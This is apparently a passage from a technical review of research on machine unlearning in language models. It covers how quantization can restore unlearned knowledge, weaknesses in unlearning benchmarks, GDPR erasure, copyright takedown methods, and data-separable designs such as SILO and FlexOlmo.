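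MUSE also relies on a single leakage test. Shi acknowledges that a model could pass it and still leak information that other tests would detect. Du, Wang and colleagues built a stricter audit in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* and could still detect unlearned texts. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticize evaluations that measure only the average case. An average over thousands of articles can look fine while a few articles, and the people they are about, remain fully exposed.

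### Knowledge that returns after quantization

Companies often quantize a model before using it, rounding its parameters to a small number of values to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that this can bring back what unlearning had removed. Across the methods with a regularizer, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit quantization, which allows 16 values, they retained 83%. With gradient ascent plus the prediction penalty, verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books rose from 13.0 to 75.6.

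Rounding hardly changed the retrained model's verbatim score on the books, which went from 14.3 to 13.6, so it did not simply make every model better at these tests. The knowledge came back because the unlearning methods had changed the parameters so little. Developers unlearn with small updates to protect the rest of the model, and rounding can erase small changes. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the largest parameter is 200, so four-bit rounding uses steps of 25 and every value from −12.5 up to 12.5 becomes 0. *QUAIL* (2026) calls these intervals buckets. If unlearning moves a parameter by 1 and its starting point within a bucket is random, it has a 4% chance of crossing into the next one. With 8-bit rounding, the steps are about 1.6 and the chance is 64%, which fits the finding that 8-bit models behaved much like unrounded ones.

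To fix this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues made bigger changes, but only in the components most involved in predicting the forget set, to limit the damage elsewhere. On the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent with retain training then came close to meeting MUSE's standard for data owners. Verbatim recall was 0, the score for questions about the books was 0.3 and PrivLeak was −6.4%, and 4-bit rounding changed little. The retain-set score was 49.3, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model. But the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 33.6 to 0.2, and its general trivia score fell from 9.1 to 0. MUSE's own measure of usefulness would not have shown these drops, because it only tests knowledge of the retain set.

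### Benchmarks that are too easy to pass

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed that some popular unlearning benchmarks reward methods that wouldn't work in practice. One is TOFU, which asks about invented authors, some of whom the model should forget. A filter that searches for the forgotten authors' names and refuses to answer gets a nearly perfect score, even though the model itself hasn't changed. It is harder to get a good score on MUSE this way, because filtering answers doesn't change the token probabilities that PrivLeak uses.

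They also combined two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model would get the first wrong and the second right. Some unlearned models refused to answer either question, while one answered both correctly. MUSE tests forgotten and retained material separately, so it would not detect these failures. In *SEPS*, Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) propose mixed prompts as a standard test.

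*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) brings unlearning methods and metrics into one framework, which includes MUSE, to make evaluations more consistent. This should make it harder for a new method to look good merely because its developers chose a favourable test, but it won't help with weaknesses that the included tests share.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Some researchers want to make models safer by using unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The WMDP benchmark tests this with multiple-choice questions on such topics. RMU, the unlearning method introduced with it, reduced a model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64% to 31%, not far above guessing. But it also cut accuracy on an ordinary virology test from 52% to 26%, so it removed a good deal of legitimate knowledge.

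Thaker and colleagues found that the method partly responds to surface cues. When they replaced one wrong answer in harmless questions from a general knowledge test with "SARS-CoV-2", the unlearned model's accuracy fell by about 28%, while the original model's generally rose. The method may therefore be suppressing answers near certain terms rather than removing what the model knows.

When unlearning is used to remove hazardous knowledge, the main concern is whether a determined person can recover it, and it matters little whether someone can tell what was in the training data. Anyone who downloads a model can quantize it or train it further, so a developer releasing one should test it after such changes. A company that runs a model on its own servers has more control and can use unlearning as one safeguard among several. A low score on hazardous questions isn't enough in either case to show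 that the knowledge is gone.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent that its use relied on. It has exceptions, including for freedom of expression. The right covers only personal data, so a novelist who wants their books removed from a model would normally have to rely on copyright law.

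The article doesn't specify whether a trained model itself contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to judge this case by case, and the Board lists membership inference among the attacks they should consider. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order measures up to deletion of the model.

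Under this standard, it would be hard to argue that a model is anonymous just because it no longer reproduces someone's data. Models are routinely quantized, so a regulator could reasonably ask whether quantization brings the data back. PrivLeak would be only partial evidence, because it measures leakage across a whole collection and an erasure request concerns one person.

Deadlines make this harder. The GDPR generally gives an organization one month to act on a request, with a two-month extension in complex cases. Lee and colleagues point out that a developer with a 30-day limit can't handle two requests together if they arrive 31 days apart. Retraining a large model every month would be too expensive, and MUSE's results suggest that repeated approximate unlearning would gradually ruin it.

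## Keeping data separable: takedown methods, retrieval, SILO and FlexOlmo

In the MUSE tests, approximate unlearning usually left traces of the data or damaged the model. A developer can instead store sensitive text where an operator can later delete it, or leave the model unchanged and block outputs that copy protected text. Shi has worked on both approaches, starting in 2023 with retrieval, in which a program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input.

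### Retrieval with an unchanged model

Earlier retrieval systems generally required developers to alter the language model or train it further. This ruled out models such as GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through OpenAI's interface. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) left the language model unchanged and worked only with its inputs and outputs.

A separate program, the retriever, turns texts into vectors and finds the documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The language model reads the question once with each document and predicts the next token each time. REPLUG then averages the predictions, giving more weight to documents that are more similar to the question:

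$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_{d} \lambda(d, c)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid d, c)$$

Here $c$ is the question, $d$ a document, $y$ a possible next token and $\lambda$ the document's weight. The weights add up to 1. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.9 with a document of weight 0.7, and 0.2 with a document of weight 0.3, the combined probability is 0.69. The documents don't all have to fit into the model's input at once, but ten documents require ten passes.

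Shi and her co-authors also trained the retriever using the language model's predictions. They measured how probable each document made the known continuation of a text, then adjusted the retriever to prefer the documents that raised that probability most. Shi reports in her dissertation that GPT-3's prediction error on the Pile fell from 0.80 bits per byte to 0.77 with a standard retriever and to 0.75 with the trained one.

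An operator can delete a document from REPLUG's store, but that doesn't remove anything GPT-3 learned from other copies during pretraining.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Correcting a document also helps little if the model ignores it. In Shi's example, a LLaMA model receives a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, the model may still answer "Two", because its training data predates the third win.

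To counter this, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding. It runs the model with and without the document and amplifies the difference:

$$p_{\text{CAD}}(y \mid c, d) \propto p(y \mid c, d)^{1+\alpha}\; p(y \mid c)^{-\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and at 0 the model behaves as usual. Suppose the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.5 with the document and 0.8 without it, and gives "Three" 0.4 with the document and 0.1 without it. With $\alpha$ = 1, "Two" scores 0.5²/0.8 = 0.31 and "Three" scores 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6, so "Three" becomes about five times as likely as "Two".

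On NQ-Swap, a test whose documents contradict what the model learned in training, the method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6 to 37.7. But it lowered the score of an 11-billion-parameter FLAN model, which was already good at using documents, from 85.5 to 82.5 on ordinary questions. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is a later variant meant to prevent such drops.

Context-aware decoding overrides the model's memory only while the document is present. If an operator deletes the document about Argentina, the model goes back to answering from memory.

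### SILO: permissive text in the parameters, the rest in a datastore

Min, Gururangan and colleagues, including Shi, also controlled what the parameters learn in *SILO Language Models* (2023). They collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text for training, and put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and private emails, in a datastore that the model retrieves from only when in use.

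Their main experiments exclude text whose licence requires attribution, since it's unclear how a language model would give credit. This leaves about 100 billion tokens, of which 59% is code and 27% legal text. Books account for 2.9 billion tokens and news for only 0.2 billion, so a model trained on this collection alone predicts novels and newspapers poorly.

The datastore compensates for this. For each token in it, SILO stores a vector representing the preceding text. As the model writes, SILO finds the stored passages most similar to the current one and uses the tokens that followed them to adjust the model's own prediction. Min and colleagues also tried adding retrieved text to the input, as REPLUG does, but this helped much less.

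They compared SILO, which has 1.3 billion parameters, with Pythia, a similar-sized model trained on the Pile, much of which is copyrighted. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Across eight kinds of text that the permissive collection covers badly or not at all, perplexity averaged 19.0 for SILO without a datastore, 12.0 for SILO with one and 11.3 for Pythia. The datastore closed 91% of the gap between SILO and Pythia.

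That average overstates SILO's typical performance, because its wide lead over Pythia on clinical notes and news offsets weaker results elsewhere. Capping each category at 100% of the gap closed would lower the average to about 72%. On the copyrighted books in Books3, the datastore closed only 28% of the gap. Each datastore also held text of the same kind as the test, while Pythia had no datastore, and adding one improves Pythia too.

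To test removal, Min and colleagues measured perplexity on each Harry Potter novel with the other six in the datastore, and again with none of them. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5 without the books, close to the model's 17.4 with no datastore. Deleting the books therefore removed most of the datastore's benefit and required no retraining.

Moving a book into a datastore doesn't settle the copyright question, because the datastore still contains a copy and the system can reproduce passages from it. Min and colleagues acknowledge that operators may still need permission. They expect that crediting sources and letting owners withdraw would strengthen a defence under fair use, the US doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, but their experiments can't test this legal prediction. The permissive part also carries risks, since some of its books are out of copyright in the United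 States but not elsewhere, and Min and colleagues did not filter out personal information.

SILO is better suited to erasure requests under the GDPR. Once an operator deletes a person's record from the datastore, the record no longer affects any prediction, as long as the training text contains no copy of it.

### Blocking copied text

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) raise a further objection to SILO in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*. They doubt that anyone can ensure that a large training collection is entirely permissively licensed, since a licensed set of Reddit posts may contain pasted articles. Developers may therefore need a way to block particular texts after training. Wei and colleagues call this a takedown, by analogy with requests to remove infringing material from websites.

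They use a different standard for takedowns than MUSE uses for unlearning. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so the model should stop reproducing the article and still be able to answer questions about it. To test this, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on CNN articles. They gave it the openings of blocked articles, compared its continuations with the originals on eight measures of similarity, and asked it factual questions.

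Besides unlearning, they tested four kinds of intervention:

- A system prompt is a standing instruction, here not to reproduce copyrighted text.
- MemFree checks each token as the model writes and picks another if it would complete a sequence from a blocked text.
- R-CAD reverses context-aware decoding. It fetches the blocked passage and lowers the probability of tokens that the passage makes more likely.
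- Random noise in the scores of the likeliest tokens makes exact recall harder.

The win rate in this table is the chance that a method copies less than another randomly chosen method.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Answers about blocked articles | General knowledge (MMLU) | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 19.6 | 40.5 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
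| Random noise | 28.9 | 3.3 | 14.7 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 35.3 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning: gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning: gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning: preference optimization | 66.2 | 28.3 | 33.1 | 1.00 |

Unlearning has the highest win rates, but even preference optimization lowers the model's score on facts by 30% and halves its score on a conversation test. R-CAD appears to have no drawback except slower speed, because it turns off when it finds no close match to a blocked text. But when Wei and colleagues made it retrieve the relevant article for every question, the score on facts fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

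They also tested copying from retrieved documents, which SILO does not prevent. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the system prompt had a win rate of 59% and no measurable loss of facts. With the 70-billion-parameter version, its win rate was only 28%. MemFree's was 63%, but it lowered the score on facts from 59.5 to 51.4. MemFree also checks only for exact matches, so the models often still reproduced text with a misspelling or an extra space.

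A win rate only ranks the methods against each other, so a method can win often and still let through long verbatim passages, as the system prompt and MemFree sometimes did. Filters and prompts also leave the text in the model, so they give no protection once someone can download the model and run it without them.

### How FlexOlmo joins separately trained experts

Min and colleagues had suggested that separate sets of parameters for low-risk and high-risk data might also reduce legal risk. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues built a model along these lines in *FlexOlmo* (2025). Several organizations can contribute to it without sharing their data, and an operator can later switch off any contribution.

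Each layer of a standard language model has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feedforward network, which processes each position separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has several feedforward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together on all the data.

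FlexOlmo starts with an ordinary model trained on public text. Each data owner receives this model and adds a second expert, which begins as a copy of the public one. The owner then trains only the new expert and its entry in the router, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the experts are compatible even though they were never trained together. In a test with four collections, the average score was 46.7 with this procedure and 38.8 without it, compared with 36.9 for the public model.

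The router multiplies a token's internal representation $\mathbf{x}$ by one vector per expert to get a score. An owner's vector $\mathbf{r}_i$ starts as the average embedding, or numerical summary, of 1,000 of their documents, and training then refines it. To join the experts, the operator stacks these vectors into a table and places the experts side by side. For each token, the model combines the outputs of the highest-scoring experts:

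$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i \in \text{Top}k} \text{softmax}(\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})\, M_i(\mathbf{x})$$

$M_i$ is the $i$-th expert, and the softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If two experts score 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. During training, each new expert competes only with the public one, not with other owners' experts. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number to the new expert's score, so it learns to handle only text that closely resembles its own data.

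To switch an expert off, the operator deletes it and its row in the router's table. Nothing else needs retraining.

### Benchmark results

Shi and colleagues trained the public model on 1 trillion tokens and seven further experts on 50 billion tokens each. The experts' seven data collections stood in for data that owners might not want to share: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The public model has 7 billion parameters, while the joined model has 37 billion and uses 20 billion of them for each token. The closest competing method was Branch-Train-Merge (BTM), which runs separately trained models and averages their predictions.

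| Model | Mathematics | Code | News writing | Poetry | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| Expert for that field alone | 53.1 | 21.0 | 77.7 | 67.5 | – |
| BTM | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 | 54.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo, no router tuning | 52.1 | 18.6 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 52.4 |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 41% over the public model, and Shi repeats this figure in her dissertation, but the averages in the table give 24%. About half of that 24% gain comes from mathematics and code, where the public model was very weak. Shi also writes that the joined model matches or exceeds the individual experts on their own tasks. This is true for news writing, but the experts for mathematics, code and creative writing each score higher than the joined model in their own field.

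In the test with four collections, FlexOlmo, which keeps the data apart, averaged 47.8, while a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the same data averaged 51.5. The joint training used twice as much computation, though, and with equal computation and half the data it reached 46.3. An organization that can't legally share its data can't use joint training anyway, and may find a loss of about four points acceptable.

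### Can others extract an owner's data?

Owners keep their documents but share parameters trained on them, so Shi and colleagues tested whether they could extract text in the mathematics collection from the model. For each of 10,000 documents, they gave the model the first 32 tokens and sampled ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

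The rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert and 1.6% for an ordinary model trained further on the same data. The public model, which had not seen the collection, scored 0.1% because some openings have an obvious continuation. These rates are low, but 0.7% of 10,000 documents is 70, which would be a serious breach if they were medical records.

The Reddit expert might have a higher extraction rate than the mathematics expert. Shi and colleagues consider mathematics the likely worst case because it was the smallest collection and its expert went through the data three times. But their data table lists 20.3 billion tokens for mathematics and only 9.9 billion for Reddit, so with 50 billion tokens of training, the Reddit expert would have gone through its data about five times. The test covers only verbatim copying, and membership inference might reveal more.

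For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect the parameters. They didn't test how much this would reduce an expert's usefulness.

### What switching off an expert removes

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) says that FlexOlmo's data owners can decide when their data is active in the model. In her dissertation, Shi calls the opt-out exact and guaranteed, which is correct for the expert itself. Without router tuning, deleting an expert leaves the same model that the operator would have had if the expert's owner had never taken part. Deletion is therefore exact unlearning of the owner's contribution, and it takes almost no computation. Quantization can't bring the knowledge back, because the parameters that held it are gone.

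Router tuning, an optional step after the experts are joined, complicates this slightly. It adjusts all the router's vectors using public documents chosen for their resemblance to each owner's data. If an owner later leaves, the remaining vectors still reflect the documents chosen to resemble that owner's data. For an exact result, an operator can repeat the tuning without those documents, or skip tuning altogether and accept an average score of 51.3 instead of 52.4.

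Copies are a bigger problem. Suppose a newspaper trains an expert on its archive, but the public model's web text includes a blog that reposted one of the articles. Switching off the newspaper's expert does not remove what the public model learned from the blog. Another owner's expert may also have learned from the article, for example if Reddit users pasted it into a discussion. The guarantee therefore depends on the collections not overlapping, and Shi and colleagues designed theirs not to overlap.

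Their news collection shows how hard this is to ensure. They built it by running a classifier on the same web crawl that supplied the public text and taking out whatever it labelled as news, so any article the classifier missed stayed in the public part. When they switched off the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks, but this doesn't show that it could no longer reproduce particular articles or answer questions about them.

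The opt-out also works only while the operator controls the model. Ai2 released FlexOlmo's parameters for download, so it can't switch off an expert in other people's copies. A data owner who may want to withdraw later would have to insist that the operator keep the expert on its own servers.

Finally, if one patient asks a hospital to erase their record, the hospital has to switch off its whole expert or retrain it without the record. Retraining on 50 billion tokens takes far less compute than repeating the public model's training on a trillion, but it's still a lot of work for one request. SILO's datastore handles such requests better, since an operator can delete a single document.

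### Use by the Cancer AI Alliance

FlexOlmo is meant for organizations such as hospitals. Shi writes that the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of US cancer centres and technology companies, is using FlexOlmo to train a language model on clinical records that never leave the centres. She reports no results. Ai2 (2025) announced a $10 million investment in the alliance and promised expertise in training large models.

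However, Dana-Farber, one of the alliance's four cancer centres, describes the alliance's platform as federated learning, in which participants train a single shared model and repeatedly combine their updates. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo to avoid this kind of coordination. Fred Hutch (2026) reported in March that the alliance was testing eight projects with de-identified data from the four centres, but it describes a different Ai2 tool, Asta DataVoyager, which turns researchers' questions into code. It's therefore unclear how far the alliance has got with FlexOlmo.
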